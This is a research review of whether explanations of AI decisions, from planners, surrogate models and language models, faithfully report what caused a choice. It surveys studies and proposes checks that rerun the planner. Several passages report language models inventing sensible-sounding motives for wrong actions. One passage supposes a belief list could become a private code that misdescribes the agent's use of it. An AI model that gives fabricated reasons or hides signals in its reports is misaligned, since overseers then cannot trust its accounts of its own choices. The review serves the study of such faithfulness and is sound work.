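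Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning the system followed from the line of explanation the second program constructs. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the second program may present a simpler one instead. Wick points out that human experts also use textbook knowledge to fill gaps in their memory of a decision, and suggests this may be why their explanations are so good. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, however, suggest that people who fill gaps from general knowledge can explain themselves fluently and still be wrong about what influenced them.

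Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether such explanations deceive the user. Their program justifies plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. If someone asks why a plan uses a cutting insert of size 15, it searches a knowledge base for a rule that supports the choice and can name the textbook the rule came from. It ignores how the planner found the plan, and can just as well justify a plan that a person wrote.

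Kühn and Birk accept that developers need a trace. But they argue that users mostly want to know whether the plan is good, and that a program that isn't tied to the planner's reasoning can alert them to a bad one. This is a strong argument for a second opinion, but a second opinion isn't the planner's reason, and neither are simulations run after the decision. Presenting a second opinion as the planner's reasoning is deceptive. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, had already separated explanation as a problem in its own right from explanation of a system's reasoning.

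Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes the opposite position to Wick and Thompson. Rudin wants engineers to use models from the start that people can understand, since these supply explanations faithful to what the models compute. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it.

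The explanation can be wrong even when its predictions are right. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model, with race as an input, to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In that case, the simpler model could predict the scores well from race, even though COMPAS never used it.

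The same objection applies to rules fitted to a planner's past decisions. But Rudin is writing about second models that are supposed to copy most of the first model's behaviour, so the objection doesn't rule out explanations of a single choice by a complicated planner. "Going in cost 16 and the long way cost 18" can be exactly right about the corridor robot's choice without showing what the robot would do under every other belief.

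Rudin also doubts that it is enough to tell people what change would have reversed a decision. A refused borrower might learn that $1,000 less debt would have got them the loan, but the smallest change that matters can differ from person to person, and the model may lack information that the people involved have. Stein's explanations are of this kind. They are better than most because the engineer can also inspect the whole cost equation, but the equation doesn't include the reasons for the estimates.

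### What interpretability costs in performance

Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, arguing that they do not necessarily perform better, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. A model with three rules predicted reoffending in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data.

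Later evidence suggests that readable models perform modestly worse than opaque ones, by an amount that varies with the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system for allocating donor kidneys settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its average decision cost is 9.1% higher than that of an opaque model, and most of the increase comes from the less certain cases.

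*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests Rudin's recommendation and provides some evidence against it. The opaque model ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an interpretable model. Predictors built from explanations of the opaque model performed nearly as well as the opaque model itself, so a user would lose little by keeping it and adding explanations. But this result concerns predictions, and Rudin's objection was that good predictions can come from the wrong factors. Rudin also worried that a separate explanation gives engineers two programs to debug, and the study includes an example. During development, reading the wrong entry in an explanation program's output inverted every explanation.

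The drawbacks can be much greater for policies that control movement. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks on simulated control tasks. Each tree had at most 1,024 leaves, or end points.

| Task | Reward, neural network | Reward, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
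| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than the network on the landing task, possibly because the network had learned quirks of its training that the tree left out. On the running and walking tasks, the tree lost about half the reward. A tree with 1,024 leaves is also hardly readable, and Ringer and Tokic then removed branches and measured the reward after each cut. In a second version of the landing task, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced its average reward from 236.5 to 206.4, though results varied widely from one landing to the next.

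Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 simplified policies and found that no type was best on every task. Trees tended to do best on Atari games, and small neural networks on simple control tasks. More interpretable policies didn't always earn less reward. The paper also distinguishes between being able to work out one action by hand and being able to read the entire policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs ten questions to reach an action, so it might explain a single choice well even though few people would read the whole tree. Both this study and Ringer and Tokic's used stand-ins for readability, such as program size, and neither tested whether people understood the policies.

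It is harder to estimate how much performance belief-based planners lose when the explanation is part of the decision procedure. All the learned planners in Stein's comparison chose between frontiers using the same three estimates, so the results don't show how much better a planner without that restriction might do. Stein expects that both the robot's performance and its explanations could be very poor in buildings that break the planner's assumptions, such as those with hallways that form loops.

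## Can a language model report a planner's reasons faithfully?

Engineers who don't want to give up performance for a readable planner can keep the planner unchanged and have a language model write the explanations. Unlike a template, which covers only the questions its author expected, a language model can answer passengers who ask in their own words. It plays no part in choosing the action, unlike models that explain their own choices.

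The danger is that a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any action without any information about the planner, because it has learned from a large amount of text in which people explain what they do. Similarly, participants in Nisbett and Wilson's research who never saw the job application gave nearly the same answers as those who had read it.

### What the writer receives

Suppose the robot goes to the corner at p = 0.3 and an engineer asks a language model why. If the model receives only a description of the building and the action, it will probably write "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked". That is correct for the robot with wheels, but the model would write the same about the robot with tracks, which can drive over a blockage and looks only to check for a meeting.

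If the model also receives the planner's belief, it can quote the 30% chance of a blockage, but it still has to guess whether the corridor, the room or the lights mattered. A full record of the comparison would add the costs, the action values, any sampled states and the rule for the final choice. The model could then report that the planner compared 13.4 with 16 and 18, and could work out that the room affected none of these figures.

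An engineer who cannot access the planner's memory can instead fit a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to its past actions and give the language model the tree's rule for the action being explained.

| What the writer receives | Accurate report | Difference-making | Process match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation and the action | by guessing | by guessing | by guessing |
| A surrogate's rule | only for quantities in the rule | if the planner responds to changes as the surrogate does | no |
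| The belief | yes, for the belief | by guessing | by guessing |
| The full record | yes | often, by recalculating | yes |

The table gives the best that each input allows. A writer can still misread a perfect record.

### Knowing the environment

A language model given only the situation and the action has to infer why the action made sense. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether language models can answer questions about an environment accurately enough to do this. They took the correct answers from a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach and calculates exact probabilities, such as the best possible chance of reaching the goal.

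Their seven environments include a slippery frozen lake, a river-crossing puzzle, a workshop with unpredictable job times and a dam with unpredictable inflow. The agent can observe the full state in all of them, so there are no beliefs to report. The questions cover:

- **one state:** how likely success is from there, and whether every successful run must pass through it
- **the actions in a state:** which is best, which is worst, and how they all rank
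- **a group of states:** whether it contains a dead end or a state that every successful run must pass through
- **two states:** which is safer, which is more promising, and which one every successful run must pass through

For each type of question, the program selected up to 20 cases that it rated hard, such as states where only one of many actions is best. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 0.85 on average. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers. On randomly selected cases, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55, about the same as guessing.

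The averages hide large differences between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing but 0.59 on the workshop, where it found the best action in 25% of the hard cases, compared with 30% for random guessing. In four environments, every score for choosing the safer or more promising state is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that there was only one pair to compare. These scores count as much towards the average as scores based on 20 states. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too wide for this to matter much, but small differences between models are unreliable. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

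Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails such questions cannot support faithful explanations of any policy in that environment. This is right if the model relies on its own understanding of the environment, but it doesn't need that understanding to copy figures such as "13.4 against 16 and 18" from a log.

Understanding the environment is also not enough to report a planner's reasons faithfully. The questions in Gross and Spieker's test concern optimal behaviour, but the robot that went straight in after ten lucky draws did not behave optimally. A writer who knew the corridor perfectly would know that looking was better, but still not know why the robot went in. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their test measures knowledge of the environment, and that a good score doesn't show that the wording of an explanation reflects what caused a choice.

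### Writing from a surrogate

When a language model explains an agent's action, its assumptions about the agent can matter more than its information about the environment. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated search-and-rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer either clears rubble as soon as it appears (the "rescue" strategy) or explores every room first (the "search" strategy). Some moves, such as walking east from a particular square, fit both strategies.

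The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent from its observed states and actions. To explain a move, their program follows the tree from the top to the action and translates the tests along that path into text for the language model. If the path checks only for unexplored rooms, even though rubble is in view, that suggests the agent is using the search strategy. They compared this method with giving the model a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead, and with giving it neither the path nor the sample.

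A human expert then graded GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each condition. When a move fitted both strategies and the agent was following "search", GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time with the tree's path and never without it. When the agent was following "rescue", GPT-4 was right 60% of the time with the past actions and 70% with no information about the agent's behaviour. These correct answers came from an assumption that an engineer near a disaster would clear rubble. Even with the path, GPT-4 identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous "search" cases.

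In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next move more accurately with explanations based on the tree than with those based on past actions, and about as accurately as with explanations by a human expert. But they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on past actions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. The statements participants marked as false or illogical were not significantly related to the actual errors. Readers therefore can't be relied on to notice what a writer has made up.

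Zhang and colleagues concede that these explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. However, a tree can predict well from the wrong factor. In the earlier example, the planner's probabilities for a wet floor and a blocked corridor were always equal, so a tree fitted to its actions could test either one and make the same predictions. If the tree tested the wet floor, the language model would write that the robot went round because of the water, when the reason was the cart.

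### Writing from the belief

A language model that is given a planner's belief doesn't have to infer it from the planner's behaviour. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, audited such a model on German electricity data. In active inference, an agent keeps an explicit belief and changes it only as far as each new observation warrants. It then picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, a score that is lower for actions likely to keep the belief accurate and bring about preferred outcomes.

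The agent estimates the demand for electricity each hour and raises or lowers generation by up to 5 megawatts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote one-sentence explanations of its actions from the old and new estimates, the latest reading, a forecast, the gap and the direction of the action. None of the models received the expected free energy of any action, so they had no record of the values the agent had compared when choosing.

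For ten hours in a row, the researchers added 600 MW to the demand reading. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. There was no mention of anything odd in the 30 explanations from those hours. In one, GPT-4o's stated reason for an increase in generation was demand of 52,780 MW, above a forecast of 52,300 MW, but the true demand was 52,180 MW.

The explanation failed to warn the operator, but it may still have been faithful. If the agent raised generation because of a false reading, a faithful explanation should cite that reading. Raval and colleagues describe the explanation as faithful to the corrupted state. Operators need a different check to find out whether the sensors work.

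It is also unclear whether the language models could have noticed the problem. The agent's normal error averages about 403 MW, and in GPT-4o's example the reading was 480 MW above the forecast and only 140 MW above the new estimate. Each explanation covered a single hour, so the models had no history to compare it with. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error. They also did not try a simple statistical alarm on the same data, so we can't tell whether the models missed something obvious or the error was too small for any reasonable alarm to detect.

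In the other part of the audit, the researchers gave each model 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way, and counted how often the model's explanation justified the move. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so in 16 cases each and Gemini in 19. The figures in these explanations were correct, but the models added a sensible-sounding motive, such as caution about costs or a wish to smooth out demand.

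Several features of the study weaken this result:

- The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, presented the choice as deliberate, and told the model to concentrate on practical implications instead of the mathematics. A model that supplied a justification was doing what it had been asked to do. Raval and colleagues did not test a neutral prompt.
- With 20 cases per model, the true rate for GPT-4o or Claude could plausibly lie anywhere from 58% to 92%.
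- All the cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers have no record of how they selected them.
- GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

The definition of a wrong action is also odd. An action counted as wrong only if demand moved in the opposite direction and the agent's own scores favoured an action in that direction. Raval and colleagues don't explain how an agent that picks the best-scoring action could have had a better-scoring alternative, and they chose this definition after running the experiment. If the agent did follow its scores, some of the "wrong" actions may have been reasonable choices that turned out badly, and an explanation could honestly justify them.

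The audit shows that a writer can quote every number correctly and still invent the planner's reason. GPT-4o would have needed the scores of the other actions to determine whether caution about costs affected the choice.

### Reading the full record

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) worked with behaviour trees, which are control programs that run through a branching series of checks and actions in a fixed order. Their test case is a robot that leads a memory exercise. The robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat, then decides whether to continue, repeat the sequence or stop.

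The researchers ran the robot with a typical simulated user, changed one attribute of that user, such as the level of frustration, and ran it again. The robot behaved differently in 196 of 200 comparisons. At the first difference in each, the researchers asked why. Since they had changed only one attribute, they knew that it was one correct answer.

Their own method finds the reason without a language model. It builds a causal model from the tree and rules about the user, then tries changes to the recorded variables until the robot would have done what the question asks about. They compared it with two language models that received descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal rules, along with the log of the run and examples of correct explanations.

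| Source of the explanation | Found the changed attribute | Explanations citing variables that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the causal model | 100% | none |
| Phi-4, asked for one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| Phi-4, asked for several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), asked for one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), asked for several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

The search has an advantage in this comparison because it returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and up to 37, whereas a model asked for one reason could name a different valid one and be marked wrong. But Love and colleagues also counted how often the models named any variable that the search accepted as a reason. When asked for one reason, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, so about four in ten of its reasons were wrong even by that standard. When asked for several, it gave the correct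 value for only 21% of the valid variables it named, even though the values were in its prompt.

The behaviour tree was deterministic, with no probabilities over hidden facts. Both language models were small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and each had to answer from one long prompt. A current frontier model would very likely do better. Still, the search shows the information was sufficient. The search could calculate what the robot would have done under other conditions, while the language models had to work it out from text.

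### Letting the writer run the planner

A language model can also calculate such things if it has access to the planner. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a simulated rover based on NASA's VIPER, which is designed to look for ice near a lunar pole. The rover must drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its exit within 24 hours. Its speed is uncertain and depends partly on its direction relative to the sun.

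The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, like the systems that An and colleagues and Lu and colleagues had language models explain. Here the language model can also rerun the planner with a different start time, an extra stop or another order of sites, and can simulate a plan many times to estimate the risk of running late. If a scientist asks why the rover doesn't visit the sites in another order, the model can test that order before answering. In one example, the planner's route took 20.15 hours and a forced alternative took 24.45, which is over the limit.

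Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions for GPT-5.4 to answer and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the answers. They measured what share of the answers' factual claims the simulation data and tool results supported.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 26.7% |
| The question and instructions | 56.1% |
| The same, plus tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| The same, plus mission documents, planner code and saved results | 90.9% |

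The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 87.8% of them. When the roles were reversed and GPT-5.4 judged Claude's answers, they scored 65.3%, but that score is unreliable because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only half the time.

Ho and colleagues call the share of supported claims "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the claims are accurate. "The route takes 20.15 hours" counts as supported whether or not the duration affected the choice of route. The assistant was weakest on the questions that matter most here, those about why the path went a certain way. Its explanations changed when the researchers reworded these questions, though it answered requests for a fact or a new plan consistently. When asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes answered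 that uncertainty only breaks ties.

The instructions may be part of the cause, because they forbid terms such as value estimates, reward functions and simulated futures. Scientists may well prefer answers without these terms, but the ban makes it harder to describe what the planner compared. In addition, the tools show what would happen under another plan but not why the planner rejected it, so scientists have to infer the reason from the result.

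### Citing a quantity and rerunning the planner

These studies point to a stricter check, in which the writer has to cite recorded quantities and a program tests whether they mattered:

1. The language model drafts an explanation and links each claim to an entry in the planner's log.
2. A program compares the claims with those entries and rejects any that don't match.
3. For each stated reason, the program changes the cited quantity, keeps everything else fixed, including the random numbers, and reruns the planner.
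4. The language model rewrites the explanation, using only the reasons that changed the action.

Suppose the draft is "I looked because there was a 30% chance that the corridor was blocked, the room might have been occupied, and looking takes only a second." All three claims match the log. If the planner is rerun with the chance of a blockage set to zero, or with the time for a look raised to 5 seconds, the robot goes straight in. Changing the probability that the room was occupied doesn't change the action, so that reason has to be cut. The final version can also include a result from the reruns, such as "If I had been sure the corridor was clear, I would have gone straight in."

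The closest published system is FAX, which Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. It splits a draft explanation into claims, edits the situation to test each doubtful one and runs the agent's policy on the edited version. For example, if the claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

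They tested FAX on 41 questions about agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One agent had learned to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and a third to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to explain their behavior. To score an explanation, the researchers gave it to the same language model that wrote the explanations and had the model predict what the agent would do in five edited situations. They then ran the agent in those situations to check the predictions.

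| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of standard explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model with those tools, no checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, told to reflect on its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

On "why" questions alone, FAX scored 54%, compared with 13% without checking. The reflection row is the most informative because it separates the effect of checking from that of rewriting. When the methods started from identical drafts, asking the language model to reconsider made practically no difference, while running the agent raised the score by 22 percentage points. Except for the raw tool output, the explanations were almost equally fluent, so fluency did not indicate which ones were right.

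The size of the improvement is less certain. The scoring and the checking use the same kind of edit, so an explanation that mentions a few tested changes may make the predictions easy. Kim and colleagues also did not compare against a language model given the same number of extra runs but not aiming them at particular claims. With FAX, more than half of the predictions were still wrong.

Two other systems use parts of the check. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) lets a language model rerun a simulation with an agent removed or its actions changed, and observe the result, before the explanation is written. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) checks finished claims against a simulator's mechanisms and outputs and, where possible, tests how sensitive the results are to changes.

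Nobody appears to have run the full check on a belief-based planner. FAX explains neural networks that have no belief or action values to cite. It can test whether a factor made a difference, but there is no log of the comparison, so it can't check the wording against one. A belief-based planner should be easier to check, since the program can look up the 30% before changing it.

Changing one factor at a time would still reject both factors when each was enough on its own, as with the likely blockage and the low battery, so the program also has to try changing them together. If the language model picks the tests, it can pick ones that its draft will pass, so engineers should choose the alternatives in advance.

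Checking a claim about purpose, such as "I looked to find out whether the corridor was blocked", requires the curtain test, in which the program keeps the planner's belief fixed and changes what looking can reveal.

The check also covers only what the draft mentions, so it would miss an omission such as the credit for photographs. To catch such omissions, the program would have to change every recorded factor in turn and give the language model each one whose change alters the action. The language model would then have to decide which of these factors the listener already takes for granted.

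## What if a language model holds the beliefs and makes the choice?

In some software agents, a language model takes the place of a separate planner. It reads a description of the situation, often writes out some reasoning, and then writes the next action, which an ordinary program carries out. The same model can also write a reason for its choice, which researchers call a self-explanation.

Suppose a language model controls the corridor robot. It writes "There is about a 30% chance that the corridor is blocked", then "look". This resembles the planner's record, but the planner had to use its 30%, because the formula for each route's expected cost contains that number. The language model may have written "look" without using its 30%, because robots in its training text usually look round corners. It also has no list of numbers for comparing the actions, like the planner's 13.4, 16 and 18.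 If the network compares the actions at all, it does so somewhere in billions of multiplications that nobody has labelled.

An engineer can still change the 30% to 1% and have the model choose again. Without such a test, we may know that agents do better with a written belief, but not whether any particular action depended on it.

### A belief written in words

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two language models. The first keeps a list of short claims about the environment, such as which rooms connect and what the agent is carrying. It may not put plans or intentions in the list. It gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "doubtful" and "unknown". The second model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the earlier history, and writes the next action.

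The researchers train the two models together by trial and error. The second earns a reward when the agent completes its task. The first earns rewards for correct and consistent claims, for using a range of labels, and for the agent's success.

They tested two small versions on three kinds of text adventure. The agents completed 72.8% and 79.3% of the games on average, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for agents trained to act directly from the full history. But the larger version did worse than its direct counterpart on cooking tasks, at 69.0% against 75.5%. Cutting the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the averages to 68.3% and 65.3%.

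These results show that a graded belief is useful in training, but the researchers trained a new agent for each comparison, so the results don't show that a label decided any particular action. None of the main experiments includes a direct test, which would mean keeping the same trained agent, changing one label from "probable" to "doubtful", and checking whether the next action changes.

The design offers some assurance, because information from earlier steps can reach the second model only through the list. If the agent goes back for a key it saw ten moves ago, something in the list must have carried that information. But the list contains many claims, and we can't tell from the design which ones affected the choice.

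The wording might also become a private code, since the first model is rewarded when the agent succeeds. For example, "possible" could become a signal to search a room next. The explanation "I searched the cellar because the key was possibly there" would then quote the list correctly but misdescribe how the agent used it. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but they don't rule it out.

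The labels are also less reliable than Singh and colleagues suggest. They converted the labels to probabilities and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps. Both figures are above 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe the result as well below it. The conversion may be part of the problem, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero, so a true claim with that label counts as almost completely wrong.

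### A belief calculated by Bayes' rule

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) keeps the belief outside the language model. An ordinary program calculates it by Bayes' rule, as a planner would, and gives the model only the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model then chooses the action.

GPT-4o was tested on a version of the tiger problem in which the agent gets one reading before its first choice and opening a door ends the game.

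| What GPT-4o used | Games with the correct door | Average number of times it listened |
|---|---|---|
| The latest reading | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| A belief that it wrote in its own words | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| A belief calculated by Bayes' rule | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |

The model opened a door on the first turn of every game, both with its own written belief and with no belief. The probabilities that the researchers extracted from its written beliefs were always 50-50, but the scoring program also recorded 50-50 when the model wrote no usable numbers. If the model did write 50-50 and then opened a door, it did not use that belief to choose.

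The calculated belief clearly made the model listen more. Its effect on finding the correct door is less certain, because a separate run of the same set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 games.

The best evidence that the action depended on the belief comes from a version in which the researchers deliberately stopped the program from taking the readings into account, so the belief stayed at 50-50. GPT-4o then listened about 19 times in 20 steps and was still listening at the end of 23 of 25 games. The model and the task were the same, so the difference in behavior came from the belief.

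This doesn't show how the model used the number. Its instructions were to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. After one reading, the belief is 85% for one side, so opening the other door has an expected score of −6.5, compared with −1 for listening. After two matching readings, the belief is about 97% and the expected score for opening rises to about 6.7. GPT-4o's behaviour roughly fits this calculation, but it would also fit a simple rule such as "open a door when the belief is above 90%".

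An engineer could tell the two apart by reducing the penalty for meeting the tiger from 100 to 5 in the task description. Opening a door at 85% confidence would then have an expected reward of 7.75. A model that calculates expected rewards would open the door, while a model with the fixed rule would keep listening.

On a second task, a simulated attack on a network of six computers, the average score was −2.80 with the calculated belief, 7.87 with the written one and −5.40 with neither. The margins of error overlap so much that this order is weak evidence of which works best. The paper's abstract reports better returns on both tasks in a comparison with six alternatives, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six.

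### Beliefs decoded from activations

When an agent doesn't write down its beliefs, researchers can look for them in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They train a small program called a probe to predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Over 200 runs and 3,194 steps, the model moved through a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It received the whole grid at every step, so no fact was hidden. "Belief" means the probabilities that the probes assign to each possible state. The researchers also estimated the model's preferences by finding which scores for the states best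 fitted its moves.

Okcu and colleagues then divided the expected loss from each move into two parts. Suppose the corridor robot goes straight in at p = 0.3. Its expected loss is 3.6 compared with a robot that knows the state of the corridor. Of this, 2.6 comes from not looking first, when looking is the best action for its belief. They call this part the belief-action gap. The remaining 1 comes from the robot's uncertainty.

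| Source of the average loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the best action for the decoded belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After the model reasons, failure to act on its belief accounts for 46% of the estimated loss and uncertainty for 54%. The study doesn't count how many bad moves came from wrong beliefs, and an uncertain belief isn't necessarily a wrong one. The study comes closest to excluding wrong beliefs in a subset of 2,465 steps where the probes identified the state correctly. The belief-action gap there was 0.288, slightly higher than overall, so errors about the state don't seem to explain the gap.

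Both parts of the split depend heavily on the estimates. The fitted preferences predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new states, with four moves to choose from. Some of the model's apparent failure to act on its beliefs may therefore come from errors in the fitted preferences.

The uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the model. In new states, the probes recovered the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The grid was available to the model throughout, so it probably didn't lose track of its position while reasoning. More likely, its activations at the end of the reasoning held less information about the map and more about the next move.

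An earlier study of the same model supports this reading. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded rough maps from the model's activations, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these maps, and reasoning shifted what the activations encoded from the layout towards the next action. But this consistency doesn't show that the maps produced the actions.

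Arghal and colleagues also found an influence that a self-explanation could easily omit. They put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. "I went left to reach the goal" would be a poor explanation of such a detour. They found the key's influence by changing only the grid, without needing access to activations.

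### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the decisions where the model clearly stated its move in the reasoning text, it did so a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words) after the preference had settled. Reasons that first appeared between those two points came too late to have produced the preference, though they may have kept it from changing.

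When the model changed its preferred move, it rarely corrected its answers about its surroundings. At intervals, the researchers asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Across 682 changes in its preferred move, the correctness of any answer changed only 14 times. In three other cases, which were selected as examples of failure, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers asked the questions separately, so the model may not have used that information when it chose.

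The written reasoning still has a strong effect on the choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined one decision's prompt with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that said the second-choice move was correct also switched most choices, while adding a neutral sentence changed only 9.6%. Because the added sentence named a move, this result doesn't show that a stated fact about the grid would have had the same effect.

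Editing the activations worked much less well. The researchers could predict from them how settled the choice was, but pushing them towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The information may still affect the choice in a form these edits didn't change.

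### What poker-playing models write, believe and do

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test that the main Agent-BRACE experiments lack. Six language models played Texas hold'em poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed styles. Each model kept a profile of every opponent, scoring traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1, and received these profiles when it chose a move. It also wrote a reason before each move.

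The researchers changed only one trait score in the prompt, by enough to turn a score of 0.5 into about 0.92 or 0.08. They repeated each condition 50 times per model because a language model can choose differently given the same prompt. Editing aggressiveness changed the move 26% of the time, and editing risk tolerance changed it 27% of the time. The shifts went in the expected direction 89% and 88% of the time, respectively, which random variation would not produce.

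So the profiles affect some moves. The model may also have considered the profile in the three-quarters of moves that didn't change, since a very good or very bad hand may settle the move whatever the opponent is like. But checking a stated reason such as "I folded because this opponent rarely bluffs" requires a test on that particular hand. A useful next step would be to check whether the moves that changed were the ones whose written reasons mentioned the opponent.

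Wang and colleagues also had language models judge the written reasons. The judges marked a reason as "rationalised" if it contradicted the facts of the game, was implausible or left out a relevant belief. They marked 31% of the reasons given before any shared cards appeared and 61% of those given just afterwards. The researchers conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

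The judges compared the reasons with the cards, the odds and the move, but had no record of what had produced the move. They could therefore fail a model that misjudged its hand and accurately reported that misjudgement, and pass one that invented a sensible reason. A second, rule-based check is more clearly flawed, because it marked all 278 high-risk moves as rationalised, which suggests it was penalising the moves rather than the explanations. The edited profiles are much better evidence of what drove the choices.

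### Can a model explain its own answer?

Most studies of self-explanation use single questions instead of sequences of actions. Many of them remove something that the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests suit language models badly, for three reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.
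- A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
- The model may answer from what it learned in training and ignore the text that the researchers edit.

Edited text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, and a request for an explanation can itself change the answer.

The first two problems require repeated runs and neutral edits, which the poker and grid studies used. The third is partly evidence against the explanation. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation is less credible if the model cites a word but gives the same answer without it. This doesn't apply when another factor was enough on its own to produce the answer, as with the likely blockage and the low battery. Stored knowledge also matters less in tasks like the tiger problem, because the training text can't reveal which door hides the tiger this time.

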